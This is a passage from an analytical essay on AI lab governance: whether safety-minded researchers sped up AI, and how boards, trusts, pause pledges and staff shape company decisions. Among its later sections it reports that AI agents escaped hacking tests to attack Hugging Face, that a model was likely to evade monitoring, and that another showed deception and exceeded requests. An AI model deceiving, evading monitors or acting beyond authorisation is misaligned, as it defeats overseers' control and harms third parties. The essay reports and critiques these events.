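The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step a participant was ahead, but this was barely significant in one version of the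 analysis and not significant in another. For people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Its best-supported finding, that participants imitated their rivals, could help either side of the argument over Anthropic. Companies may likewise copy a rival's recklessness or, as Amodei hopes, its caution.

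### The break-even point for a careful company

A simple calculation can include both the careful newcomer and the lost time that the 2013 model leaves out. Suppose that powerful AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster if no careful company entered the race. Then one enters, with these invented effects:

- It brings powerful AI forward by 6 months.
- Each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, because governments and researchers have less time to prepare.
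- The company has a 30 per cent chance of being in the lead when powerful AI arrives.
- If it leads, its care removes 5 points of risk.

The lost time adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 percentage points to the risk, and the chance of a careful leader removes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Entering the race therefore lowers the risk by 0.3 points, from 20 to 19.7 per cent. If the company brought AI forward by 7.5 months instead of 6, the two effects would cancel out.

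The next table gives the break-even value of each number with the other three held fixed, and the result of varying each one over a wide range. A minus sign means that a developer's entry into the race lowers the risk.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value | Range | Change in risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months brought forward | 6 | 7.5 | 1 to 24 | −1.3 to +3.3 |
| Points of risk added per month | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.5 | −1.2 to +1.5 |
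| Chance that the company leads | 30% | 24% | 10% to 50% | +0.7 to −1.3 |
| Points removed if it leads | 5 | 4 | 1 to 10 | +0.9 to −1.8 |

A 10 per cent change in any of these inputs has a similar effect, so the most important input is the least certain one, which here is the number of months. The ranges are invented too, but people who have worked on AI do disagree about whether particular contributions saved days or years. Someone who thinks that care makes no difference to the danger needs only the last row, because entry then adds 1.2 points whatever the company's chance of leading.

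The calculation also leaves out how the newcomer affects the behaviour of its rivals, who still lead in 70 per cent of cases. If the extra competition makes them careless enough to add half a point of risk when they lead, overall risk rises by another 0.35 points and entry becomes slightly harmful. If they instead copy the newcomer's precautions and reduce that risk by half a point, the benefit of entry more than doubles.

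### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The strongest evidence that safety-minded people saved AI developers time comes from before Anthropic existed. In 2019 several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out the scaling laws that Anthropic later used for its forecasts. Anthropic has written that this team went on to lead the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

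Safety was part of the reason for building it. Amodei, who helped lead the work, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss their values with it and correct it. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei also argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have a lead to use for safety. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei planned to use 10,000 of the best available chips when developers considered a few dozen a lot.

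OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of announcing it. Amodei's team had much more control over how quickly the model was built than over what the company did with it afterwards. The team had also published its methods, so any lead was likely to be short.

It is harder to say how long other developers would have taken. Within a year of OpenAI announcing GPT-2, the predecessor to GPT-3, larger language models had been trained by Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's had 17 billion parameters. DeepMind finished training a model larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020. This suggests several companies could have built something similar within a year or two.

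But these companies weren't working independently of OpenAI. They had seen GPT-2, which Amodei had also helped to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, brought a memo arguing for larger language models, which helped to spread the idea. Hao reports that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into such models.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group was "among the first believers" in scaling and that the idea had since become much more widely accepted. The more unusual the belief was in 2019, the more time the group probably saved others by proving it right.

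### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, with Amodei and others, showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which they preferred. The system learned what people wanted from their judgements of less than 1 per cent of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

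In January 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading faster than any earlier consumer product, Christiano defended the research. He had always expected the method to fail once AI systems did things that people could not judge well. But he argued that researchers could hardly study those failures, or get others to take them seriously, until someone built the basic version. He also thought companies would have adopted the method anyway once it became profitable. He believed ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

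Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top 10. He thought this work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argued that slowing down early gains less time than it seems to. Computer chips keep getting cheaper, so developers can later catch up quickly, and a sudden jump may be more dangerous than steady progress. Critics reply that training large models increases demand for chips, which leads manufacturers to produce more of them.

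Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano's estimate was far too low. He attributed about $10 billion of extra investment in AI to ChatGPT, and at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback. He guessed that the release had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano put it at 1 to 4, but neither had a way to measure this.

Habryka also argued that no other leading laboratory had implemented the method apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. In fact, DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with human feedback in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Irving, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, also helped lead DeepMind's project. ChatGPT was therefore not the only possible route to the market, but DeepMind's chatbot is poor evidence that people unconnected to the safety researchers would have used the method as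 early.

Christiano conceded that some of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well until models were larger, so he could perhaps have waited for others to develop training from human feedback. He also thought that critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models than against their work on human feedback. If he was right, the debate over human feedback has distracted people from the stronger objection, which is to safety-minded people's work on GPT-3.

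### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint is that it held back the first Claude in 2022. Amodei said he wanted to avoid setting off a race. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile in TIME, reports that the company finished the model that summer and that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic decided to hold it back. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

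Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic held Claude back, and that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by doing so, NDTV reports. He was less certain in 2024, when he told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic's decision in 2022 to keep Claude private probably delayed the race by a few months at most, because later that year ChatGPT started the rush that Amodei had feared. The delay may have been shorter, since a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models were, as Amodei acknowledges. Some observers also suspect that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because its staff had heard about Claude. If so, training Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic didn't release it.

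The decision is still good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about more than winning. It probably cost the company billions of dollars, by Perrigo's estimate, at a time when it had little money. But it delayed the race only briefly, because Anthropic had no control over OpenAI.

### From following the frontier to leading it

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it was careful about demonstrating new abilities. Some people took this to mean that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the best public models. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Employees have since said that this was at most a general aim at the time and never a commitment.

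In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. That October it became the first leading developer to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself.

Money helps explain the change. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and predicted that the best models would cost about $1 billion in 2024. If costs kept rising like that, a company could stay close to the frontier only by selling a great deal or attracting very large investors, and customers and investors both want the best product. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to competition with "Cool. Bring it on," and said the company was betting that safer technology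 would make more money.

Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" as of September 2026. By then the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and spoke of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf takes Amodei's worries seriously but does not think the company winning the race should decide how fast everyone goes.

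In that month's call for developers to slow down, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic. In November he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Even if it did, in three years it had gone from trying not to speed up AI progress to being one of the companies that set the pace.

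If staying behind gave Anthropic's leaders no influence over OpenAI in 2022, they could reasonably have changed their minds and tried to lead. But a leading company can no longer say, as Anthropic could in 2023, that it is only releasing what others have already released.

### Whether rivals would have got there anyway

One argument that safety-minded developers made little difference is that the basic recipe is simple. Amodei told Perrigo that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". Companies trained ever larger models in 2019 and 2020, which supports his claim, at least about the method. A famous first step can also get too much credit. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, for example, probably made little difference to when the United States built the bomb.

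Others put more weight on money. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no company except OpenAI put unlimited sums into scaling until ChatGPT showed that scaling could be profitable. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged the company to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook researchers asked for more resources and did not get them. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received $1 billion for such an expensive technology without explaining clearly how it would be used.

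Both accounts could be right, because companies can know how to do something years before they decide to pay for it. If so, safety-minded developers brought forward the spending more than the discovery, partly by founding companies. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by mid-2024, including from Amazon and Google. Without Anthropic, some of that money would have gone to other AI developers, but probably not all of it.

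Governments may also be less committed to a race than companies assume. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. If they are right, American developers can't excuse all of their haste by saying that China would have reached superintelligence just as soon anyway.

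Christiano's part may have sped up AI by only a few days, but the evidence from 2019 and 2020 makes so small an effect hard to believe for the whole group of safety-minded people who worked on scaling. Several months to a couple of years seems more likely, though this is a judgement from a handful of dates. Most of that range is beyond the break-even point in the invented example. But much of the time was lost before 2021, so the loss counts more against the decision to scale up at OpenAI than against the later decision to found Anthropic.

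### What could be checked

Some of these disputes are about facts that companies have on file:

- Budgets and minutes from Google, Microsoft and Facebook would show whether anyone had approved a model the size of GPT-3 before OpenAI announced it.
- OpenAI's internal messages from autumn 2022 would show whether news of Claude hurried the release of ChatGPT.
- Anthropic could publish dated test results for the first Claude, which would show how far ahead it was.
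- Anthropic could also list when each later model was ready and when it came out. Outsiders could then judge how much of its lead it has really given up.

Anyone can use public test scores to check whether a new model was ahead of its rivals on the day of its release. It is harder to find out whether the release made rival developers move faster, since they were all trying to improve anyway. The best evidence would be a document showing that a developer raised its budget, moved up a launch date or otherwise changed its plans soon after a rival's release, and giving the reason. But no records can show what governments and researchers would have done with an extra year.

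## How much say do safety-minded people have inside AI companies?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic expected investors and competitors to push them to move faster, so they tried to protect safety in advance through special legal structures, boards with a duty to the public, reserved computing power and written promises to stop. Most of these arrangements have since faced a real test.

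### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they insisted on an ethics board. Google never named its members, and it reportedly met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They considered the kind that charities use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind told its staff that a board of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of its work.

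By then the founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company, covered its large losses and supplied its computers. The founders could have resigned, but they could not have taken DeepMind with them. Their best chance of winning independence had been before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He runs the development of Google's leading models, which gives him far more say than the ethics board had, but he keeps the job only as long as Google's chief executive wants him to.

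### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, with the independence DeepMind's founders wanted. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefited everyone, even if investors lost money.

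In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it. It suggested that the promise might apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close or careful enough, and it has never invoked the clause. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, has asked the company how it has prepared to keep this promise.

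On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year.

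A law firm that reviewed the board's dismissal of the chief executive for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. But a board that relies on the chief executive for information cannot oversee safety if it doubts what he tells it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave another example of weak oversight when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that GPT-4 had gone into use in India before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

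Altman was back within five days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. In the meantime, the board had asked Anthropic about a merger, and Dario Amodei had declined. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted to dismiss Altman, lost their board seats. The non-profit could still legally dismiss a chief executive, but most of the directors who had been willing to do so were gone.

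### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

This promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was buying computers quickly. If it used ten times as much computing power over the next four years as it had secured by July 2023, the team's share would be 2 per cent of the total. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

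Leike resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", as quoted by Fortune (2024). Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The team's leaders had senior titles and regular access to the people who allocated computers, but nobody outside management could make the company keep its promise.

### A committee that can delay a release

Weeks later, Altman said he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

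The committee gained legal backing because of a dispute over OpenAI's plan to give its investors a more conventional company. In 2025 a group of former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The attorneys general allowed a revised version that October, but Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions they obtained in return. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the non-profit and can halt the release of a model.

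Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more data before its final review. He said OpenAI had not pushed back. This is good evidence of a working veto, although the company has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why.

The committee may still be too weak to supervise a company of OpenAI's size. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had staff of their own. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the non-profit who did not also sit on the company's board.

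### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is run by outsiders, the power to elect four of the company's seven directors. The Trust has this power because it owns a single special share. Its trustees choose their own successors and may not directly own Anthropic stock. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) adds that the Trust can block some company decisions.

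The Trust's majority has been less secure than these rules suggest. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with one of the Trust's four seats vacant. The Trust had chosen three of the remaining directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so he would have won a vote that split the board along those lines. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

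On 26 October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing divides power in this way:

- The Trust keeps its right to elect most of the directors.
- Seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else.
- Public investors get one vote per share, so, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out, they can never outvote the founders.

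The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Trust's power has no end date. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the filing leaves Mann out of this group, though the company still calls him a co-founder.

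This structure should protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders and hostile buyers, which is more than DeepMind's founders obtained. It offers less protection against the founders' own mistakes about safety. The Trust could replace directors who went along with the founders, but it has never publicly overruled the company's executives, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would.

The trust agreement is also secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders could do much to protect or weaken the Trust if their special share counts in such a vote. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the sale of shares to put more pressure on the whole structure.

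### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. Anthropic sorted models into levels, much as biologists sort laboratories by how well they contain germs. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would need level 3 safeguards, including strong protection against theft of its weights. If a model reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

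Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who stayed when Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, defended such policies in October 2023 as "pauses done right". Under them, a company would stop for a stated reason, and everyone would know what it had to do before resuming.

Anthropic's safety policy did change how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had relaxed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic could loosen this requirement just before having to meet it because the company had written the requirement itself.

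In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The company argued that a pause by careful developers could leave the least careful ones setting the pace. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, that its tests often gave unclear results, and that no company could achieve the strongest security alone. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. It would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

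Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the public reports but told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The Center for AI Safety's November statement against Anthropic also cited the dropped promise.

Kaplan's argument may be right, but it applied just as well in 2023. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when rivals are still going ahead, and Anthropic could have foreseen that they would. If competition is a good enough reason to abandon this promise, people should expect the company to abandon other promises that put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Trust did not prevent the change either, even though the change needed approval from Anthropic's board, which already included directors the Trust had chosen.

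### Models that companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless held back models they could have sold. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's research chief, Aidan Clark, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated," because OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were published. The model came out less than a month later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix security flaws before others used similar models to find them. In both cases the company's leaders made and announced the decision.

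OpenAI's staff also missed a chance to stop the swarm of AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be taking isolated tests of their hacking ability. Employees had the power to stop these tests but did not know enough to see that they should. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI's systems for monitoring the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

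On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's own framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause on the company's latest models in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

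OpenAI also gave its staff a new power to stop training. If its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The power to pause work may give safety staff more influence than a seat in a meeting, because they do not need to persuade an executive before they act.

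Days before OpenAI paused, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still had a written promise to pause, whereas Anthropic had dropped its promise and did not pause. This is some evidence that written promises matter, but OpenAI had also just suffered the most serious incident in the industry, which gave it other reasons to stop.

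The promise also had less effect on when OpenAI resumed. The company had intended to write down the safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but it restarted its largest run on 28 August without having done so. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had deployed Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring.

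OpenAI made a more expensive decision on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release Astra 6.1, the next version, planned for October. The news came a day before the company's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond what people had asked for without checking with them. Some customers said they would switch to Anthropic.

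The cancellation of Astra 6.1 is the best recent example of insiders changing a decision. By Jain's account, OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did poorly in alignment tests, so the people who designed and ran those tests had an effect even if executives made the final choice. OpenAI also had business reasons, since customers don't want a model that deceives them and another public incident could have harmed its plans to sell shares. It still planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it kept selling the previous Astra, although Britain's AI Security Institute reported that same day that this model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

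Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI's decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company had made it. OpenAI might decide differently next time, and its decision did not bind Google, Meta or SpaceXAI.

Anthropic later delayed a frontier pretraining run, according to Shaya Zarkesh's resignation letter. Amodei, the chief executive, was publicly calling for a slowdown that autumn, so the delay probably reflected his own view. The resignations and public alarm may have helped, but nobody can separate their effect from his.

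### Outside evaluators and the October firings

Outside evaluators can sometimes say things that employees cannot, because evaluators' careers do not depend on the company. Anthropic has begun to embed some evaluators among its staff. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report on it in late August. But a company can withdraw such access, and evaluators need insiders who are free to talk to them.

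OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. The researchers posted a letter about their dismissal on 8 October, and the company replied the next day.

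OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information or policies it meant.

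*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) summarises the researchers' different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They feared that the way the company handled their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

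Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the messages and the policies. But the dismissals could limit outside evaluation even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly. An employee who does not know what the company will consider sensitive may tell an evaluator less, or wait for a manager's approval.

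OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic chats. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

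### The people who left

Many more safety staff have left OpenAI by choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company.

These departures do not seem to have slowed OpenAI's releases, and they left fewer people to object to those releases. Aleksander Mądry had led the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee says Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that the company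 dissolved the Preparedness team too in August 2026 and divided its work among others.

People who left did win one clear change. OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. When journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, the company dropped them and released former employees from their promises. It had little to lose by giving way, which was partly why they succeeded, since the terms embarrassed it and did not help it build models. Zvi relates in *OpenAI #8* that current and former employees then called for a right to warn the public about dangers.

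### When staff can bargain

The largest show of staff power at an AI company worked against the directors who had tried to restrain its chief executive. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed.

The employees' threat to leave worked for several reasons. If nearly all of them had left, OpenAI could not have run its products or trained new models. Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire everyone, so employees could leave without losing their salaries or much of their work. Their demand was simple, and they could all make it within a few days. Microsoft and the other investors also wanted Altman back. The directors had the legal right to refuse, but if they had, they might have been left in charge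 of a company with almost no staff.

The staff had different motives. Many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Others feared that OpenAI would collapse, and Campbell testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to prevent that. Someone who cared about safety could therefore have signed the letter, especially since the directors had barely explained the dismissal to the staff.

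Safety researchers have had few of these advantages when they wanted a company to slow down. OpenAI had only a few dozen of them in 2024, and they left one at a time over several months. Their specialised knowledge was scarce, but the company did not need it to release its next product. Investors did not want a slowdown either. Job offers from rivals made it easier for the researchers to leave, but gave OpenAI little reason to change if it could manage without them.

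Safety staff have more power when a company cannot go ahead without their approval. Kolter's committee has this power over releases, and the staff who respond to OpenAI's monitoring alerts have some of it over training. Both powers depend on rules that other people made. The committee's power is probably more durable, because OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general, while managers could change the alert rule on their own.

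The employees who train the models and keep the computers running, as Coxon and Zarkesh did, naturally have the most bargaining power. If most of a company's pretraining researchers refused to start a run until it met a safety standard, managers would struggle to replace them within weeks. But this work also speeds up AI most directly, so a worried researcher who takes such a job to gain a veto adds to the danger as long as the veto goes unused. The veto also requires colleagues to act together, and many may not join because they disagree about the risk or have too much money in company shares.

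The power researchers have because their work is needed may not last long, as the physicists in Chicago found when they objected to using the bomb. AI systems are already helping to build their successors. As these systems take over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to train its next model, and researchers' threats to stop work will matter less.

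## Have AI companies and their staff shaped what governments do?

Researchers who can make their employer change its plans may also affect the government that buys from it. Google was one of the contractors on Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage using AI. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

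In June 2018, Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. Internal emails showed that Google had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, so the staff had changed a fairly important decision. They had scarce skills and could easily find other jobs, and Google earned enough from advertising to afford to lose the contract.

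The staff had much less effect on the military. The Defense Department turned to other companies, including Palantir, and by 2024 American forces were using Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. When Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he had reportedly insisted that Google not put DeepMind's technology to military use. But he co-wrote the 2025 announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

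### Anthropic's two limits on Claude

Anthropic used its contracts to limit how government agencies could use its model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company let them use it for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making each decision.

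These contractual limits were weaker than they sound, because Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The limits did not worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and on weapons controlled by AI alone. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not protect people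 from the surveillance he feared.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits, which implied that Claude was essential.

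Amodei refused on 26 February and offered, as he had before, to help the department move to another supplier.

### The penalty and the two court cases

The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This went far beyond cancelling a contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic gave evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

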